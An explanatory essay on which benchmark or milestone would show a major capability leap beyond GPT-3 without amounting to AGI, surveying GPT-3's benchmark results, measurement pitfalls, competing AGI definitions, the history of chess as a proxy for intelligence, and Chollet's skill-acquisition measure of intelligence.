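# Which benchmark would show a major capability leap beyond GPT-3 without yet amounting to artificial general intelligence

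## GPT-3 in 2020 and what would count as a leap beyond it

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model (a program that continues a piece of text). It could write poems, translate, do simple arithmetic and answer exam questions without separate training for any of these tasks. Its release led forecasters to ask what an AI system might achieve that would be clearly beyond GPT-3 but short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on how wide that range is and how well the system must perform.

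Two people who disagree about what AGI is cannot settle a bet on when it will arrive, and a forecast for 2050 gives no feedback in the meantime. So forecasters look for a nearer point that they can check. It may be a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. More broadly, it may be a milestone, which is any stated achievement, in a test or out in the world, that a judge can declare reached or not reached.

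One early attempt used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the exam a few months after GPT-3. Seventy-three forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prizes in 2021 by predicting the best score any system would reach by set dates. Their average forecast that September was that a system would reach about 60% between June 2022 and June 2023. DeepMind's language model Gopher had scored 60% by December 2021, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the model. The forecasters learned within three months that their estimate was at least half a year too late, a kind of correction that a forecast about AGI doesn't offer.

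### How GPT-3 worked

GPT-3 learned only by predicting the next token in a text. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The network outputs a probability for every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. This procedure gives the model no way to change a token it has already produced. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reported a network of 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion (*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, 2021). The context window, the text the model can take into account at once, held 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. Instructions, examples and answer all had to fit inside it.

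GPT-3 stood out from earlier models because it needed little preparation for a new task. The usual method was to train a model further on thousands of examples of the task. With GPT-3, a user could put a few worked examples in the prompt and leave the parameters unchanged, which is what "few-shot" means. For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a prompt containing a line naming the subject, up to five solved questions, the new question and the word "Answer:". They counted whichever of the letters A, B, C and D GPT-3 gave the highest probability as its choice.

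GPT-3's training text comes largely from the internet, as do many test questions, so the training data can include test questions or their answers. This overlap, called contamination, can make a test measure memory rather than ability. OpenAI tried to filter it out, but a bug left some in place, and Brown and colleagues then checked how much it might have affected the scores.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a new set of language-understanding tasks because models had overtaken non-expert people on its predecessor, GLUE, in little over a year. By early 2021, the model DeBERTa had scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, above the human baseline of 89.8.

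### GPT-3's measured limits

Several groups measured GPT-3's limits. Brown and colleagues reported its results on SuperGLUE, arithmetic and reversed words. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school contests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python exercises in which a program passes if it runs correctly on hidden checks.

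The last row of the table below uses a model's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-3 dates from May 2020, nearly five doublings earlier, so the trend implies a horizon of roughly nine seconds. That figure is extrapolated, not measured, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

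| Test | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 71.8 | 89.8 |
| Two-digit addition | 100% | – |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | – |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% | – |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% | – |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% | – |
| Restoring a word from its reversed spelling | 0.44% | – |
| MMLU (57 subjects; guessing gives 25%) | 43.9% | 34.5% for crowdworkers, about 89.8% for experts |
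| MATH (competition problems) | 5.2% | 40–90% |
| HumanEval (short programs, one attempt) | 0% | – |
| Time horizon on software tasks | about 9 seconds (extrapolated) | the scale itself is human working time |

The human scores in the table were obtained in very different ways. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), the human score on six of the SuperGLUE tasks comes from the majority vote of five crowdworkers on 100 sample questions, so it is not really one person's score. The range for MATH comes from six university students who had an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator. The one who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. The expert figure for MMLU, which coincidentally matches the 89.8 for SuperGLUE, is an estimate based on the marks of top exam candidates,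 with educated guesses where no marks existed.

On MMLU, GPT-3 was already ahead of people without special training in 2020, so outscoring an ordinary person would not by itself show a leap beyond GPT-3. It was still far below expert level, and its accuracy varied by subject, from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry, which is about what guessing would give. It could spell out the acronym that schools use for the order of arithmetic operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

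The score of zero on HumanEval may not come from the full-sized GPT-3. The paper's abstract attributes it to GPT-3, but the body attributes it to a GPT model with 12 billion parameters. The paper also reports near-zero scores for all the GPT models, so the full-sized one would probably not score much higher.

### Three meanings of "a leap"

The simplest sign of a leap is a much higher score on something GPT-3 could already attempt, though that is not enough by itself. A rise on MATH from 5% to 90% would be such a sign, and anyone can check it. But UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9% on MMLU, against 43.9% for GPT-3 in the same paper, and DeBERTa beat GPT-3 on SuperGLUE by more than 18 points. Neither had GPT-3's range, so it would be odd to call either a major leap. Codex is a harder case. OpenAI made it by further training a GPT model of at most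 12 billion parameters on Python code, and it solved 28.8% of HumanEval at the first attempt. The gain was real, and programmers soon had a product built on Codex, but the improvement was almost entirely within one skill.

One reasonable standard for a "much higher" score is that GPT-3's makers could not have reached it just by building a larger GPT-3. The MATH benchmark looked promising by that standard. A version of GPT-2 with extra training in mathematics scored 5.4% on it, and GPT-3 did no better despite having more than a thousand times as many parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if the trend held, a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, and concluded that the field would need new algorithms. A system that reached 40% soon afterwards would have had some advantage over GPT-3 other than size.

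A leap can also fail to show up in benchmark scores. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen thought the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a change in kind because GPT-3 could learn a new task from its prompt. He found it odd that the standard language benchmarks showed so little of this, and suggested that a better measure might resemble the visual puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, on which GPT-3 scored zero.

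A leap could also mean doing a kind of task that GPT-3 could not attempt at all, such as working towards a goal for several hours or controlling a machine. Brown and colleagues listed among GPT-3's limitations that it only predicted text, took no goal-directed action, and had no grounding in video or the physical world. One participant in the LessWrong forum thread *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* proposed having a language model direct a robot to make a cup of tea in a kitchen, with the camera's view turned into text to be fair to the model.

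A zero on a task that GPT-3 had no means of attempting is hard to interpret, because it may reflect only the lack of a camera and a motor. Some of these tasks are also trivial. A thermostat controls a machine for years, which GPT-3 could not do, but no one would call a thermostat more capable than GPT-3. The task has to be difficult for some reason other than GPT-3's inability to attempt it.

Finally, "leap" can mean an advance of the whole field, whichever system makes it. The baseline is then everything AI could do in 2020, and GPT-3 mainly marks the date. GPT-3 could not play the board game Go at a superhuman level, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero already could, so a language model that learned to do so would show something about language models but add little to what computers could do at Go. In 2020, no system could drive safely on ordinary roads in all conditions, so the first to do so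 would count as a leap, even if it had nothing in common with GPT-3.

The three meanings of "beyond" can give different answers because abilities don't fall on a single scale. One system is indisputably beyond another only if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. Neither a driving system nor GPT-3 is beyond the other in this sense, since the driving system cannot summarise a letter and GPT-3 could not keep a car in its lane. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order. Averaging scores over tasks would rank every pair, but the ranking would depend on which tasks were included. GPT-3 would have scored about as well as random guessing on a version of MMLU that contained only college chemistry.

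Measuring tasks by how long they take people does not remove the difficulty. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) points to simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics, which people do quickly and AI systems do badly, and to other tasks that would take a person extremely long but a machine very little time. He still thinks the steady trend in time horizons suggests that they measure something real. But that trend applies to the software and reasoning tasks in the test suite, and it does not put a driving system and a language model on the same scale.

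A leap beyond GPT-3 in the strict sense should therefore require a system that keeps GPT-3's breadth and adds to it, but a milestone for tracking the field can be met by a system that does one hard thing and nothing else. Both standards are sensible, but they allow different candidates, and much of the disagreement about which milestone to choose comes from not saying which standard is being used.

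### Failures that a better prompt or tokenizer would cure

Some of the low scores in the table are weaker evidence about GPT-3's abilities than they seem. The clearest example is the 0.44% on reversed words, where the model had to turn a string such as "egdirb" back into "bridge". The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, passes a common word to the network as one or two tokens that don't show its letters, so the model could learn the spelling only from indirect evidence. The reversed string is harder still because it breaks into different and rarer tokens. A tokenizer that passed on one letter at a time would remove this obstacle but might not improve the model's reasoning, knowledge or planning. If a forecaster had chosen reversed words as the milestone, it could have been reached just by changing the tokenizer.

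GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic may come partly from its tokenizer, which is the same as GPT-2's. A participant in *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* counted 819 numbers between 0 and 1,000 that have their own token, but only 88 more up to 10,000. So a three-digit number is usually a single token, while a four-digit number is nearly always split into several. GPT-3's accuracy at addition falls from 80% with three-digit numbers to about 25% with four-digit numbers. This suggests that the tokenizer contributes, but longer sums also need more carrying, and only an experiment that separated the digits could show how much of the drop is due to the tokenizer.

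GPT-3's 29.2% accuracy on two-digit multiplication needs another explanation, since numbers that short are rarely split up. The cause may be the prompt, which made GPT-3 answer at once, whereas people write down intermediate results when they multiply. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes later work on "chain-of-thought" prompts, whose examples include the intermediate steps, and reports that they bring out mathematical reasoning in large language models without further training. On MATH, however, Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2021 that models that wrote out a solution first gave fewer correct answers than models that answered directly.

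The same model's score can change a lot with the prompt or the number of attempts. GPT-3 scored 37.7% on MMLU with no examples in the prompt and 43.9% with five. Codex went from 28.8% on HumanEval to 70.2% when Chen and colleagues allowed 100 attempts per problem and counted it solved if any attempt passed. If a new system beats GPT-3 by a similar margin but uses a better prompt or more attempts, that result does not establish a leap.

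If any failure can be blamed on the prompt, no failure counts against the model. A participant in the same forum thread asked how anyone would know that they had found the right prompt. The complaint is fair, and I doubt it has a general answer, but forecasters can prefer tasks that stay hard however the prompt is worded. The same participant also asked whether GPT-4 would be able to do his taxes. For GPT-3, the forms, receipts and rules would have overflowed the 2,048-token window however he phrased the request. A longer window would not by itself make a model a competent accountant, but rewording a prompt is not enough to reach a milestone that takes hours of work and hundreds of pages.

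## What would count as artificial general intelligence

The lower limit of the question is clear because GPT-3 is one system with published scores, but AGI has several incompatible definitions, and success on a benchmark can satisfy one while falling short of another. Mark Gubrud coined the term in a 1997 article on military technologies. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001, and he and Ben Goertzel popularised it. They meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, point out that this doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Later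 definitions differ mostly in how they specify the two.

### The main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person to direct each step. The charter gives no figure for "most" and doesn't mention physical work, a good part of any economy. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not have physical work in mind, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. They also object that some abilities associated with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. A system also creates economic value only once someone deploys it, and the law may prevent that however capable the system is.

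OpenAI's other statements about AGI are too loose to settle whether a system qualifies. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that people would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published that year put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

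Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in place of a single threshold. It rates a system by performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks on which it performs that well). An "Emerging" system (Level 1) is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" system (Level 2) reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system (Level 3) at least the 90th, and an "Exceptional" system (Level 4) at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system (Level 5) outperforms everyone. The comparison group depends on the task. For English writing, it includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English.

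Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most non-physical tasks, though it may be much better at some of them. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but reached only the Emerging level on most tasks, including mathematics, so they classed it as "Emerging AGI". They think Competent AGI best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, including Legg's, and that the definition in OpenAI's charter is closer to Level 4. Their September 2025 revision still listed Competent AGI as not yet achieved.

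The scale has six levels of performance, including a Level 0 for systems without AI, but only two levels of generality, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead proposed five grades of generality, based on the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered. Finer grades would suit this question better, because many of the systems between GPT-3 and AGI are broader than a chess program but narrower than a person.

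Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU and MATH, took another approach and listed the abilities that an AGI must have. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper divides these abilities into ten domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on cognitive tests. Each domain is worth 10 percentage points, and a score of 100% means AGI.

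| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

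The zeros for memory storage come from questions about details such as the name of a person met yesterday or the ending of a novel draft discussed yesterday. Anyone can grade a system on such tasks, so two graders may reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are also a choice. Without the two sensory domains, GPT-4 would have 34% of the remaining points and GPT-5 would have 59%, which shrinks the gap from 30 percentage points to 25.

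In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores for only these two models. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, guesses in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5.4 with suitable software around it would score higher, especially on memory, but he doubts that it would reach 100%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise if people get better at their jobs. A system able to do all this work would still not count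 if it cost six times as much as a professional.

The institute asked its panel of AI experts whether most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and expected it by 2050 if it happens. The median for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts, was 2047.

Google DeepMind returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in which Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks and tools to a system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then finding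 the system's percentile on each faculty. They don't combine the results into one score or say which profile amounts to AGI, but they hold that a system that falls behind people on any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They published no scores for actual systems, and they see large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

### What divides them

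OpenAI's definition and that of Morris and colleagues cover only "most" tasks, so a system could meet them and still be very bad at some. Hendrycks and colleagues allow no such gaps at a score of 100%, and the Forecasting Research Institute allows them only within an occupation. Strength in every area is a demanding requirement, even for people. By definition, half of the people in Burnell and colleagues' sample are above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. The faculties are surely correlated, so the real share would be larger, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one.

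The choice between average people and experts has a similar effect. Todd prefers skilled people as the standard because employers don't fill jobs with people picked at random. But different people are skilled at different tasks, and no one matches the median translator, tax lawyer, programmer and radiologist at once. On a list of professional skills, no human would therefore count as Competent AGI.

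Most of these definitions exclude physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues leave it out because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". They started from a psychological model of 16 broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that they omitted six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and bodily coordination. Morris and colleagues think that physical skill makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They allow that a machine may need a body to learn some things about the world, in which case a body would be a means of reaching AGI but still not part of the definition.

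One of the five tests that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed in 2022 was physical, requiring a system to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives physical skill far more weight. Its generality score is G = 0.5 × C + 0.5 × S, where C is the average over four kinds of reasoning and S is the score for sensorimotor ability, so a perfect reasoner without a body would get 50%.

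Leaving physical skill out seems right for a definition of intelligence, since a person who becomes paralysed and can no longer cook is no less intelligent. It is harder to justify in a definition based on work, because much valuable work is manual. It is also not always obvious which tasks are physical. Driving involves moving a vehicle, but a machine can easily turn the wheel, and the hard part is recognising what is on the road and predicting what it will do.

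The definitions are vaguest about reliability. Morris and colleagues say that a model that writes code but is not reliably correct isn't yet performing well enough, but a percentile alone doesn't measure reliability. A bookkeeping system could do better on average than most bookkeepers and still make one ruinous error a month. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system's results can vary wildly when it repeats a task, particularly one with many steps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also finds that Hendrycks and colleagues don't state whether it is enough for a system to perform when someone prompts it.

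A system may also have many skills but little ability to learn new ones. Neither OpenAI's charter nor the Forecasting Research Institute's definition mentions learning, though some jobs require it. Morris and colleagues consider the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. Burnell and colleagues add that a system should retain what it learns, which many current systems do only during training or within a single context window. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence itself by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

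### One system under each definition

Suppose a system drives safely in all conditions and wins gold medals at mathematical olympiads, but can do nothing else and forgets every new skill within a week. It isn't AGI under any of these definitions. Driving and contest mathematics are a small part of paid work, and on the scale of Morris and colleagues the system is narrow however well it does them. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, it would score only 40% even with full marks in mathematics, reasoning, vision and speed, which is lower than GPT-5's score.

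The result is less obvious if the system is also affordable and performs at the 95th percentile of skilled people on every non-physical task that doesn't depend on a recently learned skill.

| Definition | Is it AGI? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Possibly | Whether manual work counts, and how much work depends on skills learned on the job |
| Morris and colleagues | Unclear | It reaches the Expert level on most tasks, but learning new tasks is a prerequisite |
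| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | It scores at most 90%, with nothing for long-term memory storage |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Probably not | It fails if recent learning matters for more than a tenth of the tasks in any one occupation |
| Burnell and colleagues | It lacks human generality | It is far behind people on memory |

Morris and colleagues don't specify how long a new skill has to last, so it is unclear whether this system would meet their criteria for artificial general intelligence. It could learn a card game on Monday, play it well until Sunday, and then lose the skill. That is a kind of learning, but a person would normally remember the game for longer.

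Its users could save notes on what it had learned and feed them back every Monday. Under OpenAI's charter that might be enough, if the system handled the notes without help and got the work done. Burnell and colleagues would test the system together with its built-in tools, so automatic note-taking could raise its score. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such arrangements, which they call "capability contortions". They argue that filling a long context window with past material takes a lot of computation and fails for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They also warn against relying on the total score, and their example is almost exactly this case, a score of 90% with a zero for memory storage.

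### Whether AGI has already arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that ChatGPT and its rivals were already AGI, because they could discuss and do so many things. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, made a broader case in a 2026 *Nature* Comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, and concluded that present systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards".

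Part of Chen and colleagues' evidence is a Turing test from March 2025, in which judges chatted by text and tried to tell people from programs. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the humans. Chen and colleagues also cite AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, its work with leading mathematicians on proofs, and scientific hypotheses it produced that experiments later confirmed. They start by assuming that humans have general intelligence, which comes in degrees. They accuse some critics of "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism" for answering every success by predicting failure at the next step.

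The accusation is fair against anyone who never commits to a threshold. It applies less easily to Morris and colleagues or to Hendrycks and colleagues, who published their thresholds in advance. Chen and colleagues have a better point about fairness, since some of those thresholds would exclude every individual person. But a person who can't translate or program can usually learn to, and will still know how a month later. If a system can't learn and retain new skills in this way, its long list of skills is weaker evidence of general intelligence than the same list would be in a person.

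In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus rejects the conclusion that AGI has arrived. He argues that benchmarks test specific abilities under controlled conditions, so success on them does not entail general intelligence. He also objects to redefining AGI as the ability to do a large share of economically useful work. However, he co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which sets a standard that a future system could meet. The Turing test is the weakest evidence against his view because, as Morris and colleagues note, it often shows how easy people are to fool.

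Another objection is that comparing outputs treats people and language models as similar black boxes, even though engineers built the models and know they work by predicting tokens. This would matter if AGI had to think as people do, but both DeepMind groups deliberately consider only what a system can accomplish.

Todd checked the systems of early 2026 against four prominent definitions of AGI and found that they met none. He judged them worse than almost everyone at managing projects that last more than a couple of days, dealing with people who try to cheat them, and learning from experience beyond about a week. Some of those gaps may have narrowed since. Some of them seem to him to be in the models' own skills, and even if the models were intelligent enough and lacked only the right software around them, nobody would have built an AGI yet.

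Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026) makes a more modest claim about GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model of 2026. It holds that Astra meets the consultancy's own definition, published 13 months earlier, of the first of four stages of AGI. Forrester describes systems at this stage as effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, and concedes that they are unreliable and do not adapt to a user's preferences over months. Forrester and Morris and colleagues both use the label "competent AGI", but Level 2 in Morris and colleagues' scheme requires competence at most cognitive tasks, so Astra could meet Forrester's definition without meeting theirs.

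If Chen and colleagues are right, AI went from GPT-3 to AGI in less than six years, and the benchmark would have to be something that a system achieved along the way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig put the interval at only three years, which leaves few candidates. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, the median expert expects the interval to be thirty years. In the meantime, a system could outperform the best accountants, lawyers and programmers and still fall short of AGI because it was a mediocre architect.

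## Skill at one task and general ability

None of these definitions would count excelling at a single task as AGI. But many researchers once expected that only a generally intelligent machine could excel at certain tasks, and their usual example was chess. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, suggested in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. In 1957, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*.

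Douglas Hofstadter speculated in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as a person. He suggested it might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. It couldn't hold a conversation. It relied on minimax search, in which a program tries out its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, and so on for several turns. The program then scores the positions at the end of each line of play and picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies.

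In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis noted that Deep Blue could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis was writing after Kasparov had won an earlier match, and he thought Hofstadter was still right about something deeper. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak, which required an ability to abstract that Deep Blue lacked. Deep Blue's victory in 1997 showed that a program could win without that ability.

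### Why winning at chess did not take general intelligence

The expectation rested on a short argument:

1. People need general intelligence to play chess at championship level.
2. So anything that plays chess at championship level has general intelligence.

In people, skill at chess is usually a sign of general ability. Newell wrote in 1973, based on studies of people, that chess involves planning, evaluation, complex perception and several kinds of learning, including study from books. Chollet adds in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that no one is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that could also be used to learn many other things. But nearly everyone has enough general intelligence to learn chess, and champions probably differ from other people more in their talent for the game and years of practice than in general intelligence.

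The second statement follows from the first only if we also assume that anything that does the task must do it the way people do. Someone who can multiply ten-digit numbers in their head has an exceptional memory, but a calculator can do the same multiplication and is good at nothing else. Chollet argues that general abilities are enough to master chess, but that there is no clear path from mastering chess to general abilities.

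Chess also suits a specialised method unusually well, because the rules never change and both players see the whole board. The Chess Programming Wiki quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, as observing that chess programs rely on having only a limited number of continuations to follow at each move.

To argue that some other task requires general ability, one would have to show that no specialised method can do it, which is much harder than showing that nobody has thought of one. In 1958 nobody knew a specialised method that could beat the world chess champion, but one turned out to exist. Hofstadter later dismissed Deep Blue's success because it revealed nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard, according to Longreads' *the man who would teach machines to think*. That objection is fair if the goal is to understand the mind, but it implies that a machine can win at chess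 without thinking like a person.

### AI-complete tasks

People still make the same argument when they call a task "AI-complete", meaning that no machine could do it without general intelligence. Some write "AGI-complete" instead. Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", and Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 doctoral dissertation, explaining that solving any one AI problem would mean solving all the others.

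NP is a class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. One of them asks whether any route through a list of cities is shorter than a given distance. Finding such a route may take a very long time, but checking one only requires adding up its length. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in the class can be quickly converted into it, which is called a reduction. Mathematicians have proved this for many problems, including the one about routes, so a fast method for any of them would give fast methods for all of them. The reductions are proven, although nobody has proved that no fast method exists.

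There is no agreed proof of this kind that any problem is "AI-complete". A reduction needs exact statements of both problems, and nobody has an exact statement of "understand a newspaper article", let alone of the set of all AI problems. In 2012, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a formal definition in which a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and there is a fast way to convert any other AI problem into it, but this assumes the set of AI problems is already defined.

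Yampolskiy suggested the Turing test as an example. The idea has some appeal because a judge can ask the machine to solve any problem that can be put into words. But it works only if the judge has unlimited time and enough expertise to recognise a wrong answer. The judges who took GPT-4.5 for a human had only an ordinary chat with it, so they tested a small part of what people can do.

Researchers have also called computer vision and machine translation AI-complete, and language models now translate well. Anyone who still calls translation AI-complete has to say either that these models are generally intelligent or that their translations aren't good enough. Some people also call driving AI-complete, but no proof exists for that either. If a task really were AI-complete, it couldn't serve as a milestone short of AGI, because any system that could do it would already be AGI.

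### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

As computers took over tasks thought to require intelligence, some observers suspected critics of changing the standard for intelligence each time. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever someone got a computer to do something new, many critics said it wasn't thinking. Chollet answers that this complaint confuses a process with its product. Engineers needed intelligence to work out how to make a machine play chess, but the resulting program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes down a proof.

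This answer is less decisive when a program learns its skill from data, because the program then works out some of the task itself, and one has to ask how well it learns. Chollet points out that developers can reach almost any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited training data. OpenAI Five beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it.

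He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the test differs from the training. The formula for this is, in slightly simplified notation:

I = average over all tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

The last three quantities compare lengths of computer programs. S is the shortest program that does the task well enough in the test, and R is the shortest program that gets the best possible result on the training situations. A is the learning system before training. H(S) is the length of S in bits, and H(S given A) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given A.

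| Term | What it stands for | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| ω | Value of being able to do the task | Chosen by whoever applies the formula |
| θ | Level of skill required | Chosen for each task |
| p(C) | Probability of a given course of training C | The sum covers only courses after which the system reaches θ |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty | H(S given R and A) ÷ H(S) |
| P | Prior knowledge | [H(S) − H(S given A)] ÷ H(S) |
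| E | Experience | Relevant new information received at each step, added up and divided by H(S) |

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with a program that has to label points on a line after being given two examples, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). A very short rule, "true if the number is above zero", fits both, but it fails if the next point is −0.1 and the correct label is "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. The difficulty rises with how much one has to add to the simplest program that fits the training examples to make it pass the test. If that program already passes, the difficulty is zero, and so is the task's contribution to the system's intelligence.

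Experience (E) is measured as information, so practice counts only to the extent that it provides something relevant and new. If a fast learner has absorbed everything in ten lessons, the next ninety add nothing to its E, whereas all hundred count for a slow learner that needs them. E can therefore exceed 1, which means the system had to receive more information than the solution contains.

Suppose two systems learn a board game, and both always score 80% on the test. The shortest adequate program is 1,000 bits long, each system starts with 100 bits' worth of it, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. The value ω is 1.

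| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Test score (θ) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Practice games | 50 | 5,000 |
| Relevant new information per game | 8 bits | 0.98 bits |
| Experience (E) | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| Prior knowledge (P) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (P + E) | 0.8 | 0.08 |

A benchmark that reports only the score would rank A and B equally, but by this formula A is ten times as intelligent at this task. B played a hundred times as many games, but the ratio is only ten because B's games contained less that was new to it. A third program might score 80% without any practice because its programmer had built in 950 of the 1,000 bits. With only 50 bits missing, its generalisation difficulty could be at most 0.05, and its result would be about 0.04, half that of B.

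Nobody can do this calculation for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job, and people will disagree about the values ω. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker notes that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training text, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language in three years. If we count only experience, the child seems thousands of times more efficient. But evolution has also given the child an unknown amount of prior knowledge, which belongs in P.

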